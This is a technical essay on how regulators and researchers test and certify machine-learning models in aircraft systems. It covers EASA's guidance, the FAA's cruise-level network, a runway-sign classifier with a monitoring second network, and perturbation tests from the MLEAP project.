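Synthetic data is thus most useful where real data is scarcest, which is also where it is hardest to check. An applicant can compare the model's errors on real and simulated pictures of the same conditions inside the envelope. A large difference would be strong evidence against the simulator. Close agreement would support it, but wouldn't prove that it is accurate in conditions that nobody has photographed.

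EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, which reproduce the results of an existing high-fidelity model that takes more computation to run. Their test data can come entirely from the high-fidelity model, because its output is the answer the network should give. The applicant must then establish how accurate the high-fidelity model is. Networks that compress the tables of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system, are similar, because the original table gives the expected answer for every entry. Werner and colleagues note that this compression loses some information, and that other researchers have therefore proposed a hybrid design, called Safety Net, that keeps the compressed data correct.

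EASA suggests adding adversarial inputs to the data and retraining the model to make it more robust. Retraining on failed test cases is sensible, but the developer can then no longer use those cases as test evidence. For safety-related applications, EASA wants the test data set to share no data point with the training or validation data. Suppose the runway camera fails on 200 foggy pictures and the developer trains on them. If the new model then passes all 200, the developer knows only that it has fitted those pictures, and it may still fail in fog on the next approach.

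A developer can spoil a test set by using it repeatedly, even without copying any pictures from it. If an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer who trains twenty such models and submits the first to pass has a 64% chance of getting one through, assuming their results are independent. In practice the results would not be fully independent, but repeated attempts would still make a lucky pass more likely, which is why EASA warns that repeated rounds of improvement may require a new test set.

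The 200 old pictures remain useful as a quick check that the fault has not returned in later versions. For evidence, the applicant needs new foggy pictures, preferably from other flights and other airports. The applicant also needs to rerun the nominal tests, because retraining may have changed the results in clear weather. New adversarial cases are easier to obtain, since the applicant can rerun the search program on the retrained model.

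### What changes with the assurance level

In Chapter D of the concept paper, EASA grades its objectives by assurance level. An applicant may have to satisfy an objective with independence, satisfy it without independence, or decide for itself whether to satisfy it. Independence here refers to who does the checking, as in DO-178C, not to the independence of data sets. The grading also depends on how much the system does by itself, from assisting a person to working with one as a team.

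EASA attributes its initial exclusion of levels A and B to limited experience and a lack of accepted methods for some of the harder objectives. In conventional systems, an applicant can sometimes justify a lower level for one item because an independent item backs it up. EASA does not allow this reduction for items within the learned part, so a runway camera keeps its level even if it has an excellent fallback.

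EASA also expects strict independence between the data sets at higher levels, but suggests that low-criticality applications might have an "acceptable ratio" of data common to the test set and the training and validation sets, without giving a figure. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with its ban on common data points in safety-related applications, because a level D application can still have a minor effect on safety. An applicant at level D can avoid the problem with little extra effort by keeping the sets fully separate.

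Generalisation bounds are harder to obtain for unsupervised learning, in which the training data has no labels. This is partly why EASA initially limits its guidance on unsupervised learning to level D. If a later safety assessment raises a model from level D to level C, the applicant has to work out which additional objectives apply and which of the old records still count.

### Coverage instead of a ratio

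Under EASA's Issue 02, the test data set and the stability tests should cover the whole ODD, every requirement should have verification cases, and the performance evaluation should cover all pairs of ODD parameters. Issue 02 does not set a ratio of nominal to robustness cases.

On the usual reading of pairwise coverage, this last condition can be met with few tests. If four parameters, say distance, height, visibility and sun angle, are each divided into five bands, there are 625 combinations of all four but only 150 pairs of bands from different parameters. Each test picture covers six of those pairs, so 25 well-chosen pictures can cover them all if every combination is possible. Some combinations won't be, such as a distant runway in poor visibility, and EASA expects applicants to identify infeasible corner cases. Twenty-five pictures are too few to establish a success rate, and they could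 miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as fog, a low sun and a short distance.

EASA mentions a finer completeness check that divides the input space into boxes and counts the data points in each. The example would have 625 boxes. An empty box shows the applicant where evidence is missing, which a ratio of nominal to robustness cases would not show.

A ratio would also be easy to manipulate. A tester who makes ten noisy copies of each of 1,000 clear pictures has 10,000 robustness cases and 1,000 nominal ones, which looks cautious. The copies add no new scenes, so the set may still contain no pictures of fog.

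### Drafts since Issue 02

Several texts that could replace or supplement Issue 02 have appeared since March 2024, but none is final yet. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a proposal for new rules that is open to public comment. According to EASA, it contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness and responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, a general European Union law on artificial intelligence.

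Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported a three-month consultation and a second notice planned for 2026, which would add the general framework to the regulations for each branch of aviation. The second notice matters more to manufacturers because it would connect the specifications to the rules under which EASA approves aircraft. EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists the first notice among the agency's recent work, but not a second.

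EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. According to the announcement (EASA, 2026), the scope now also includes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), symbolic AI, and systems that operate with a person at a distance or with nobody present. EASA mentions no change to the tests for supervised models in the announcement.

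*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the opening chapters, allows some closer comparison with Issue 02, though only at second hand. The disclaimer that the text is not "definitive or detailed guidance" is unchanged, but the position on assurance levels seems to have changed. Issue 02 permits no reduction for items inside the learned part, while the essay describes a possible one-level reduction for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would have a floor and would exclude the most catastrophic failures. The essay also mentions "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data. These could give applicants many more real nominal cases, but storms and sensor faults would be as rare in that data as they are in service.

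A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, is writing an industry standard, to be numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a draft. Like EASA, the committee excludes levels A and B and models that learn in service. It also limits the first issue to supervised learning and excludes information security. A developer who followed that issue might therefore still need to give EASA some evidence on adversarial inputs, at least where the concern is a deliberate attack.

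For verification, the slides describe a performance-based approach that treats safety in machine learning as "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is similar to LM-09, under which the applicant measures an error rate and compares it with the rate the safety assessment allows. The slides describe no separate pass criteria for stability, fog or out-of-domain input, which Issue 02 separates from average performance. If the final standard merged them into a single threshold, it would be weaker on this point than EASA's paper, but a slide is poor evidence of what the standard's objectives will require.

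The committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot in August 2025 and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases should follow by the end of June 2027, so the first users may have to apply the standard for six months without them.

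| Text | Status in early October 2026 | Binding on an applicant? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since 1 August 2024, with duties phased in | Yes, as law; Article 108 links it to aviation rules |
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | No, though EASA may refer to it in a project |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal of November 2025 | No |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed 12 August 2026 | No |
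| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 | No |

Issue 02 can still affect an individual approval, because EASA may refer to it in a certification review item, which records how the agency and an applicant will handle a particular question in one project. When discussing that item with EASA, the applicant can also agree on figures the paper leaves open, such as the permitted error in fog or the size of a perturbation, before testing begins.

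## The FAA and a neural network that recommends cruise levels

EASA wrote its objectives before it approved any machine-learning applications, while the FAA began with individual projects and planned to draw wider guidance from them. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach top-down and the American one bottom-up. Their main American example is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests a cruise altitude to the pilot.

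### A small network in place of a long calculation

The best cruise level changes during a flight. As an aircraft burns fuel, it gets lighter and can usually fly more efficiently higher up, although a stronger headwind there may cancel the gain. Conventional software can calculate the best level, but this takes a lot of computing, so Collins used a compact neural network instead. In his 2023 slides, Cofer lists an "optimal flight level" function among the simple, low-criticality uses of machine learning. He notes that such uses have conventional alternatives and that the network only saves memory or computing time.

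The function is at DAL D because it only makes recommendations, and the pilot decides whether to follow them. Collins wanted an easy first case. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, told a conference panel that the function "wasn't a new capability" and that the goal was to test the certification path. Evans (2025) reports in *Certifying the Future*, an account of the panel, that this took over a year of work with the FAA. Ford also stressed that the frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, so a tester needs to run each case only once.

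### An agreement on how to comply

An issue paper is a document in which the FAA and an applicant settle a certification question that existing guidance leaves open. The FAA also uses issue papers for conventional designs. According to the FAA's *Transport Airplane Issues List* (2025), an applicant whose aeroplane has a design dive speed very near the speed of sound may need one to establish how to comply with the rule on flutter, a self-reinforcing vibration of the structure. The issue paper does not change the rule. Where a rule does not anticipate a design, as with certain roll manoeuvres under electronic flight controls, the FAA adds requirements through special conditions.

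Collins began with a white paper that described the network's architecture, intended use and ODD, the training data and how the company had collected and prepared them, and the training procedure. It also included test results for accuracy, reliability and criteria specific to the function. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and recorded this means of compliance in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. It applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment. Being only one component of a larger piece of software did not reduce the assurance required of the network.

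This is good evidence that the FAA will consider a neural network under its existing rules. However, agreeing on a means of compliance doesn't amount to approving a product, and Bezzecchi and colleagues do not say whether the FAA has since approved equipment containing the network. Neither they nor Evans gives the network's inputs, permitted error or test results, so their accounts don't show how demanding the tests were. Both accounts also rely on people from Collins, since Cofer is one of Bezzecchi's co-authors.

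The white paper's summary doesn't mention robustness tests separately. If Collins relied on DO-178C for the software, it would still have needed them, even at level D.

### Why this function is easy to test

In NASA slides, Neogi (2023) recommends moving on to functions that have clear requirements, a way to check the output, and a way to intervene when the output is wrong. The cruise-level function has all three. A requirement can limit the error in feet, the conventional calculation gives the right answer, and the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation.

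As a hypothetical example, suppose the network takes the aircraft's weight, the air temperature and the headwind, and outputs an altitude that ordinary code rounds to a permitted cruise level. A tester picks 20 values of each input, spread evenly across the ODD, and runs both the network and the conventional calculation on all 8,000 combinations. The conventional calculation provides the reference outputs, so nobody has to label the data, and the tester can see where in the ODD the network's errors are large.

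This grid contains both nominal and robustness cases. At 2,168 of the 8,000 points (27%), at least one input is at its limit, so these points are edge or corner cases. An even grid gives a rare combination, such as a very heavy aircraft in extreme cold, as much weight as a common one. To estimate the average error in service, the tester would have to weight each point by how often its conditions occur.

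The tester still has to account for the gaps between grid points. Cofer suggests analysing the network's gradient, the rate at which its output changes with its inputs, to find an upper bound on the output between training points. The same idea works for test points. Suppose the largest error on the grid is 150 ft, and analysis shows that the error can change by at most 40 ft between neighbouring values of any one input. Every point in the ODD is within half a step of a grid point in each of the three inputs, so the error can't exceed 150 + 3 × 20 = 210 ft anywhere. The conventional calculation needs the same analysis, because a sudden jump in the correct answer could push the error above this bound.

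For simple systems, Cofer also suggests rounding each input to a value in the training data. The network then receives only inputs that testers have tried, though its answers are coarser. But when there are few enough possible inputs to test them all, as with 8,000, a stored table of the answers would do the same job without a network.

In perturbation cases, the tester should apply the stability limit to the altitude before the final rounding. If the permitted levels are 35,000 and 37,000 ft, an altitude of 35,900 ft rounds down and one of 36,100 ft rounds up. A tiny change in temperature can therefore move the recommendation by 2,000 ft, even though neither recommendation is bad.

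Invalid inputs, such as a negative weight or a stale temperature, need the same tests as in the landing-gear function. Range checks also catch any single input outside the ODD. But if the network has no input for the state of the engines, these checks would miss an engine failure, just as they would miss dirt on the runway camera's lens. The surrounding system would need to detect the failure and withdraw any recommendation that the aircraft could no longer follow.

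### How the grid grows with each input

A grid with 20 values per input has 20ⁿ points for *n* inputs. The times below assume that the conventional calculation takes a tenth of a second per point and that the network's running time is negligible.

| Inputs | Grid points | Time on one computer | Time on 1,000 computers | Share of points with an input at its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 13 minutes | Under a second | 27% |
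| 6 | 64 million | 74 days | 1.8 hours | 47% |
| 10 | 10.24 trillion | About 32,000 years | About 32 years | 65% |

Six inputs are still manageable with enough computers, but ten are not. A tester could use only three values for each of ten inputs, the two limits and the middle, which gives 59,049 points. But neighbouring values would then be half the input's range apart, and the tester would learn little about what happens between them. The error bound also gets looser with more inputs. With the same 40 ft per step, gaps in the 20-value grid add at most 60 ft to the error for three inputs, 120 ft for six and 200 ft for ten.

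A grid of test cases is impractical for models that take images. A small grey-scale picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible pictures. Nearly all of them would look like random dots, so most of the tests would be irrelevant. The cruise-level case is therefore little help in choosing test pictures for a runway camera.

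### Six characteristics of a trained model

In technical meetings with industry, the FAA has described six engineering characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its operational requirements. It expects applicants to write requirements for each system based on these characteristics and to show that the deployed system meets them. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the definitions. The last column below is an inference from those definitions.

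| Characteristic | The FAA's meaning | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data | Nominal |
| Behaviour | The output inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Both: nominal and adverse-condition cases inside, out-of-domain cases outside |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | Nominal |
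| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | Mainly nominal |
| Sensitivity | The change in the output when the input is perturbed | Robustness, through perturbation cases |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover the domain of valid input values | Supports both |

Precision and expected error can differ widely. A network that memorised the answers at 8,000 training points would have perfect precision on them but could make large errors on inputs between those points. Expected error concerns these new inputs, so it is close to what EASA examines under generalisation.

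The level of confidence could also support robustness evidence if the system calculates it for every output. It could then withhold a cruise-level recommendation when confidence is low. Testers would have to check that confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs, because a network can produce a wrong output with high confidence.

The FAA defines unintended behaviour more narrowly than Cofer, who uses the term for the Boeing network's failure to turn away from an oncoming aircraft. If that encounter was inside the ODD, the failure would count under the FAA's wording as an error within the network's intended behaviour rather than as unintended behaviour. An applicant who promises "no unintended behaviour" should therefore state which definition applies.

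No characteristic is specific to adversarial cases. Sensitivity could include them if the tester searches for the worst perturbation rather than trying random ones. No characteristic is specific to fog inside the ODD either, so the applicant would need to set a separate error requirement for it.

### Judging the model or the way it was made

The FAA is concerned that the draft joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, emphasises development processes over evaluation of the deployed model. The concern is reasonable, because a team can follow every step of a good process and still produce a network that gives bad recommendations. Ford took a similar view on the panel, saying that Collins verifies each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, however it is implemented.

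When presenting the draft standard at an FAA meeting, Jahn (2025) raised the lack of traceability in a learned design. The argument for process evidence is that an inspector who cannot trace the design has to rely on tests, and so needs to know how the developer obtained the test data. For example, an inspector can learn only from the development records whether the test pictures came from the same landing approaches as the training pictures.

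Process evidence matters more when testers can't examine the finished model completely. An inspector who doubts the developer's results for the cruise-level network can pick thousands of new points and compare the network's output with the conventional calculation, however the developer trained it. New labelled pictures of runways are much more expensive, so for the camera the inspector has to rely on the developer's records.

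Collins's white paper covered the training process as well as the test results, even though the network was small. The FAA hasn't dismissed process evidence in general either. RTCA reported that Trung Pham, the FAA's chief adviser on machine learning, stressed the importance of traceability at a workshop. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance", while its 2024 roadmap keeps existing methods except where they are clearly insufficient. These positions are compatible if applicants add new evidence to the existing framework, as Collins did.

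### Overarching Properties and foreseeable conditions

The FAA and NASA are also considering organising the evidence around properties of the product. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) develops safety arguments from three Overarching Properties, which could become the basis of an alternative means of compliance for software that existing standards cannot assure. The FAA sponsored the report, but it is not FAA policy.

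A product must have three properties. Intent means that the defined behaviour is what the users and the aircraft need. Correctness means that the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the product beyond the defined behaviour has no unacceptable effect. The landing-gear warning that stopped when its altimeter failed could have Correctness but lack Intent, if pilots needed it to continue.

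Nominal tests mainly support Correctness. Robustness tests also support it, because foreseeable conditions include difficult ones. Out-of-domain and adversarial cases are also relevant to Innocuity, since they can expose unintended behaviour.

Paul and colleagues treat the specification of foreseeable operating conditions as a separate topic that supplements the three arguments. The AVSI consortium had already asked, in *Final Report AFE 87*, what objectives would show that a learned system meets its intended function in all foreseeable conditions, and recognised that those conditions "may need to be bounded". An ODD bounds them for the model, but other conditions can still occur. An engine failure is foreseeable even if the cruise-level network's ODD excludes it, so the applicant still has to show that the system responds safely.

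The report's example is much harder than recommending a cruise level. In a hypothetical system, three cameras and a neural network estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway centre line after touchdown, and the autopilot uses these estimates to steer. The researchers assume DAL A to make the analysis more rigorous. They had previously tried their arguments on a DAL D example, but its minor consequences and fairly simple operating space limited what they could learn. The cruise-level function has the same limitations. They hold that analysing the model in isolation is not enough for safety-critical uses, and they connect its accuracy, robustness and data to the hazards of the whole system.

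The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) is more general. It is meant to provide a common basis for discussing the criteria and approval of highly automated aircraft systems, along with the pilots and operators who use them. The FAA calls it an initial step, so an applicant still has to agree on the details of the tests for a particular model.

In August 2026, AIN (2026) reported that the company Merlin said it had closed an issue paper on the machine-learning language processing that lets its automated pilot talk to air traffic control. The issue paper was part of the New Zealand aviation authority's certification programme, not an FAA one. A tester can't divide everything a controller might say into 20 evenly spaced values, and no conventional calculation gives the right reply, so such a system needs another way to choose its test cases.

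## A runway-sign classifier taken from level D to level C

Airport images, like the things a controller might say, are hard to arrange on a grid. Researchers from the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center faced this problem with a neural network that finds airport signs in camera images. In 2021 they had proposed treating a trained network as low-level requirements, for which level D has no objectives. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) tried this on a prototype, and *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) extended the prototype to level C.

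The classifier works while the aircraft taxis. The same network could serve three uses, and the use determines the level.

| Use | What the system does | DAL |
|---|---|---|
| Flight bag | Announces each sign to the pilot, who still looks out for signs | D |
| Safety monitor | Warns of signs such as "do not enter" and can brake the aircraft; the pilot can override it | C |
| Autonomy | Guides an aircraft that taxis by itself | B or A |

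### Requirements and images

At level D, the system has to recognise a sign less than 75 metres away and up to 20 degrees to either side, in normal light and clear visibility. It must respond within half a second and be right at least 95% of the time. Dmitriev and colleagues chose these numbers arbitrarily, because the study wasn't part of an aircraft project and included no formal safety assessment. Passing the tests therefore couldn't show that a 5% error rate would be safe.

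The network takes a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels and returns a box around each sign, classed as mandatory (red) or information (yellow). Standard text-recognition software then reads the words. The study leaves that step out, so its results cover finding a red sign but not telling "no entry" from a runway number.

Most of the images came from FlightGear, a flight simulator. A script looked up each sign's position, placed a virtual camera at random distances, offsets and headings along an assumed taxi path, and saved the view. It also calculated the box around the sign, so nobody had to draw it. An ordinary PC produced about 30 labelled pictures a minute. The researchers varied the weather and the time of day at four American airports and kept 500 pictures. By their percentages, about 275 were for training, 75 for validation and 150 for testing. They also labelled by hand about 50 real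 frames from publicly available footage, such as YouTube videos taken from cockpits.

The researchers shuffled the simulated pictures at random before dividing them into training and test sets, so near-copies of the same view could have ended up in both. Dividing the pictures by sign or by airport would have prevented this, but they don't mention doing so.

### Normal-range and robustness evidence

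| Test pictures | Number | What counts as a pass | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-range, simulated | About 150 | Right class, and a box that overlaps the true one by more than 50% | 95% of signs |
| Robustness, simulated: objects with text that are not signs | Not stated | No detection | 95% of pictures |
| Robustness, simulated: signs in low light or poor visibility | Not stated | Correct detection or no detection | 95% of pictures |
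| Real | About 50 | The same criteria | The same |

Dmitriev and colleagues calculate the normal-range score by dividing the number of correct detections by the number of signs present. They call the result precision, but this ratio is usually called recall. Precision normally means the share of detections that are correct. Under their definition, a network that found all 100 signs in a test set and also reported 40 signs that did not exist would score 100%. Only the robustness pictures without signs can reveal these false alarms.

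The robustness score has the opposite gap, because a network that never reported anything would pass every robustness case and fail only the normal-range ones. Reporting nothing in poor light is defensible for a level D aid, since the pilot is still looking for signs. But the pilot gets no message that the aid has stopped working, and so can't tell whether it missed a sign or there was no sign to report.

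The network scored above 99% on the real and simulated test pictures combined, but the researchers give no separate figures for normal-range, robustness and real pictures. In a combined set of 250 pictures with one sign each, a score above 99% allows up to two failures. If only ten of those pictures were robustness cases, both failures could be among them, making the failure rate for robustness cases 20%.

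The share of real pictures is also unclear. The paper puts it at about 30% of the final simulated set, but 50 real pictures would be 10% of 500 and about a third of the 150 test pictures. Schumann's slides on the study, *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part 2*, give 20% of the test set. Fifty real pictures would be slightly too few in any case, because a tester needs 59 independent pictures with no failures to show a 95% success rate with 95% confidence.

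The test pictures also influenced the model. When it scored too low, the researchers looked for causes and mostly found too few training pictures of some condition or badly placed boxes in the labels. They corrected these, retrained the model and tested it again until it passed. The repairs were sensible, but the model then needed a new test set. The researchers also trained the model further on the real pictures after testing on them, and they don't say whether they measured the 99% before or after that training.

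### One requirement from wording to objective

Under requirement RSC-DNN-2, which repeats a system requirement almost word for word, the network must "operate under normal lighting conditions and with clear visibility". The testers put the pictures for each requirement into a folder named after it. Pictures in good light support the DO-178C objective that the code complies with its high-level requirements, and dark or murky ones support the objective that the code is robust with those requirements. Reviewers then checked that every requirement had test cases and that the tests met the criteria for both nominal and robustness testing. This review supports a third objective, on test coverage.

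This chain is complete, and an inspector could follow it without examining the network's internals. However, the requirement does not specify visibility in metres or a light level, so two testers could classify the same picture of a sign at dusk differently, one as a normal-range case and the other as a robustness case. If the network gives no output, the test fails under the first classification but passes under the second.

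The ambiguity gets worse at level C. Dmitriev and colleagues kept the first study's operational requirements but added requirements on the data, which must now include rain, snow, fog, dawn and dusk. Previously, it was acceptable for the network to give no detection in fog. If fog now belongs to the operational design domain (ODD), a foggy picture is an adverse-condition case and the network should find the sign. The researchers don't say whether it should or whether giving no detection is still acceptable.

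The data requirements also list three airports, three ranges of camera height and three ranges of sideways offset. With the four kinds of weather, four times of day and three ranges of distance, this makes 1,296 combinations, more than twice the number of pictures in the FlightGear set.

The listed distances run only from 10 to 16 metres, although the system must recognise signs up to 75 metres away. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses a maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots and a maximum deceleration of 6 m/s² for a similar braking system. At that speed and deceleration, an aircraft needs about 20 metres to stop, even if it brakes at once. The data sets may contain more distant signs, but no data requirement specifies them.

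### What level C added

DO-178C and its supplement on model-based development add objectives at level C that don't apply at level D. Dmitriev and colleagues analysed 23 of them, excluding those for source code. They count 14 as met directly, four as met by tests of the model rather than of the installed code, and five as justified by the architecture.

The researchers' table gives the architecture as the reason for only four of these five. Two of the four concern derived requirements and the tracing of low-level requirements to high-level ones, and the other two concern test coverage of the low-level requirements and of the code's statements. By elimination, the fifth concerns how data and control pass between parts of the software. For that one, the recommendation in the table is to use traditional methods, which the researchers did not apply in this study.

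One of the four objectives met by model tests is that the code be robust with low-level requirements. For the installed code, the researchers propose back-to-back testing, which means running the code and the trained model on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. This can show that the conversion was faithful, but a faithful copy of a model that misses signs in fog will miss them too. The step up to level C added a great deal of protection around the network, but the researchers leave the analysis of the model's stability and robustness to future work, along with the detection of out-of-domain input.

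That protection consists of a second network and a monitor. The first network, YOLOv2, finds and classifies signs in one step, and the researchers trained it in MATLAB on the FlightGear pictures. The second, Faster R-CNN, proposes places where a sign might be and then examines them. A different person built it in Python and trained it on pictures from another simulator, X-Plane. The requirements also include different electronic hardware, but the researchers don't list hardware among the differences they achieved.

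Both networks process the same camera image. If they output the same class and roughly the same bounding box, the monitor passes on the first network's output. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid. On this basis, the researchers argue that each network needs only level D assurance, although the system is at level C.

### Two networks in the same fog

When a robustness test reveals a failure, the monitor can withhold the wrong answer but cannot correct it. It can withhold the answer only if the other network behaves differently on the same picture.

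| First network | Second network | What the monitor does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Passes the answer on | Sign reported |
| Wrong class | Correct | Withholds the answer | Error caught |
| Misses the sign | Correct | Withholds the answer | Error caught, but no sign reported |
| Wrong class | Same wrong class, similar box | Passes the answer on | Error reaches the crew or the brakes |
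| Misses the sign | Misses the sign | Not specified; there are no boxes to compare | Probably no warning at all |

The failure in the last row is the worst for a system that brakes at "do not enter" signs, and it is also the most likely joint failure in thick fog.

Agreement between boxes is measured by intersection over union, the area that both boxes share divided by the area that either covers. The researchers set the limit at 0.32 to keep the output available for more than 95% of pictures. Two boxes of the same size can pass with slightly less than half of their area in common. The limit is in fact looser than their target required. From the curve they fitted to the results, about 2% of pictures fall below 0.32, and a limit of about 0.39 would still have kept 95% available. (They print a standard deviation of 0.54 for this curve, which is impossible for values between 0 and 1. Its parameters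 imply 0.15.)

The more serious problem is that the researchers set the limit by availability alone. They don't report how many wrong answers the monitor stopped or let through. They ran both networks on the FlightGear test pictures to measure the overlap, so they could have counted how often both failed on the same picture, but they published no count.

Other experiments suggest that joint failures would be common. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, give an approximation for two networks that each fail with a small probability p:

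P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between the two networks' failures, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the networks always fail together. When p is 1%, independent networks fail together on 0.01% of pictures. With a correlation of 0.6, they fail together on about 0.6%, so the second network removes less than half of the failures.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation on handwritten letters and on small photographs of animals and machines. When two networks shared their training data, architecture and method of setting the initial weights, it was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for photographs. When all three differed, it was still 0.58 and 0.65. Separate training data accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and a different architecture made almost no difference. If the same holds for airport signs, training on the X-Plane pictures lowers the pair's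 correlation more than choosing Faster R-CNN does. The networks were small and the images simple, so the figures themselves may not carry over.

Fog can make both networks fail on the same sign even if they share no flaw. Suppose each sign network has the failure rates of the invented runway camera that scored 99.0% overall but failed on half of the foggy pictures, which were 1% of the total. Suppose also that the two networks' misses are independent within each kind of weather. An engineer who assumed the misses were independent across all weather would expect both networks to miss the same sign once in 10,000 pictures. But both would miss a quarter of the foggy signs, or about 25 in 10,000 pictures.

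Conventional software has the same weakness. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than chance would explain. It also cites later work by Hatton, who found that using several versions can still improve reliability even if they aren't independent. The second sign network is therefore probably worth having, but it should not count for a whole assurance level until somebody has measured how often both networks fail together in each condition.

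Giving the models different inputs might help more than using different networks. Delseny and colleagues list separate sensor chains among the ways to make redundant models dissimilar, but warn that their independence is hard to demonstrate. Gottschalk and colleagues also got lower correlations when each network was given a view of the object from a different side, though still not low enough to treat the failures as independent. Fog would affect a second camera on the same aircraft as well as the first. An airport map combined with a satellite position would fail in other circumstances, so it would be better to pair with the first network.

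### A certifiable system without a certificate

The researchers' claim for level D is fairly strong. The objectives they left out, such as compatibility with the target computer, don't depend much on machine learning, and they showed how to trace test pictures to written requirements. They demonstrated a way to organise the evidence, but an applicant would still need more pictures and separate results for each condition.

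Their claim that machine-learning systems can attain level C is weaker, because it depends on lowering the level of each network. EASA's Issue 02, published a few months later, doesn't allow this for items inside the learned part. No authority has certified the classifier. The abstract of *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, the talk on the first study, acknowledges that at the time of the study there was no recognised means of compliance even for low-criticality systems.

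Reliance on simulated images also weakens the evidence. EASA prefers real test data, and the level C study reports no new real pictures. The second network achieved an average precision of 100% on its test set, but the researchers give neither the size of that set nor a result on real images. Using two simulators reduces the risk that both networks learn the same artificial look, but it doesn't help with conditions that both simulators omit or render poorly, such as water on the lens or glare from a wet taxiway.

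### Air Sight and a later braking study

*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives more robustness figures for Air Sight, a level D system. Air Sight uses a YOLOv8 network to identify military and civilian vehicles from a surveillance aircraft. After the researchers added random noise to the validation pictures, 79% of its detections were correct and it found 75% of the vehicles. They call the loss of performance minimal, but give no figures for the clean pictures. They also used the validation set rather than a separate test set.

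Air Sight scored 92 out of 100 for robustness and 74.7 overall, which the researchers class as "moderate assurance". Robustness counts for less than 9% of the overall score. If Air Sight had scored zero for robustness and the same elsewhere, it would still have received about 67 and dropped only one class, to "limited assurance". The sign study's separate pass marks are better here because good documentation cannot make up for a failed robustness test.

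Pai's braking study derives its performance target from a hazard, which the sign study did not do. The target covers only the alert for "No Entry" signs, and losing that alert would have a minor effect. An earlier safety assessment allowed missed signs to cause a failure on at most 4 flights in 10,000. Pai halves this figure, assuming two such signs on an average four-hour flight. The resulting limit is far stricter than the 5% of signs that the sign classifier may miss, but it applies after the system has combined 12 successive pictures, whereas the sign classifier judges each picture separately. The 12 pictures show the same sign in the same weather, so in fog the errors on them are no more independent than the errors of two networks given the same picture.

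## Choosing perturbations in the MLEAP project

Dmitriev and colleagues tested their sign classifier on dark and murky pictures without specifying how dark or murky a picture had to be. To choose robustness cases properly, a tester has to decide which disturbances to apply, how strong to make them and which ones to combine. Researchers in the EU-funded MLEAP project (Machine Learning Application Approval) worked on this from May 2022 to May 2024 while looking for practical ways to meet EASA's learning-assurance objectives. The contractors were Airbus Protect, an Airbus subsidiary that advises on safety; LNE, the French national testing laboratory; and Numalis, which sells software for analysing neural networks. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the project's final report, expresses the contractors' opinion and doesn't bind the agency.

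EASA's later drafts are not final, so an applicant would still plan for the objectives that MLEAP tried out. At a conference hosted by EASA in July 2024, the researchers rated LM-12, on stability, as low risk to implement and LM-13, on robustness, as medium risk (EASA, 2024).

### What the researchers tested

*MLEAP*, a summary of the project by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, describes its three aviation applications. The first transcribes air traffic controllers' speech, with a target of at most 10% of words wrong. The second finds dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%. The third is ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X, with small networks replacing its large tables. The researchers also practised on open data, for example with a classifier that looks for craters in pictures from the Rosetta space mission.

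| Model and test data | Disturbance | Severities | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 damage detector, 522 pictures | Gaussian blur | 0 to 9 | One class of dent fails at most severities; the other drops, then levels off at about 30% |
| Same | Horizontal or vertical motion blur | 0 to 9, 10 pixels per step | Both classes fail |
| Same | Gaussian noise | 0 to 9 | Both classes fail, one slightly later |
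| Same | Extra brightness | 0 to 9 | Both classes fail |
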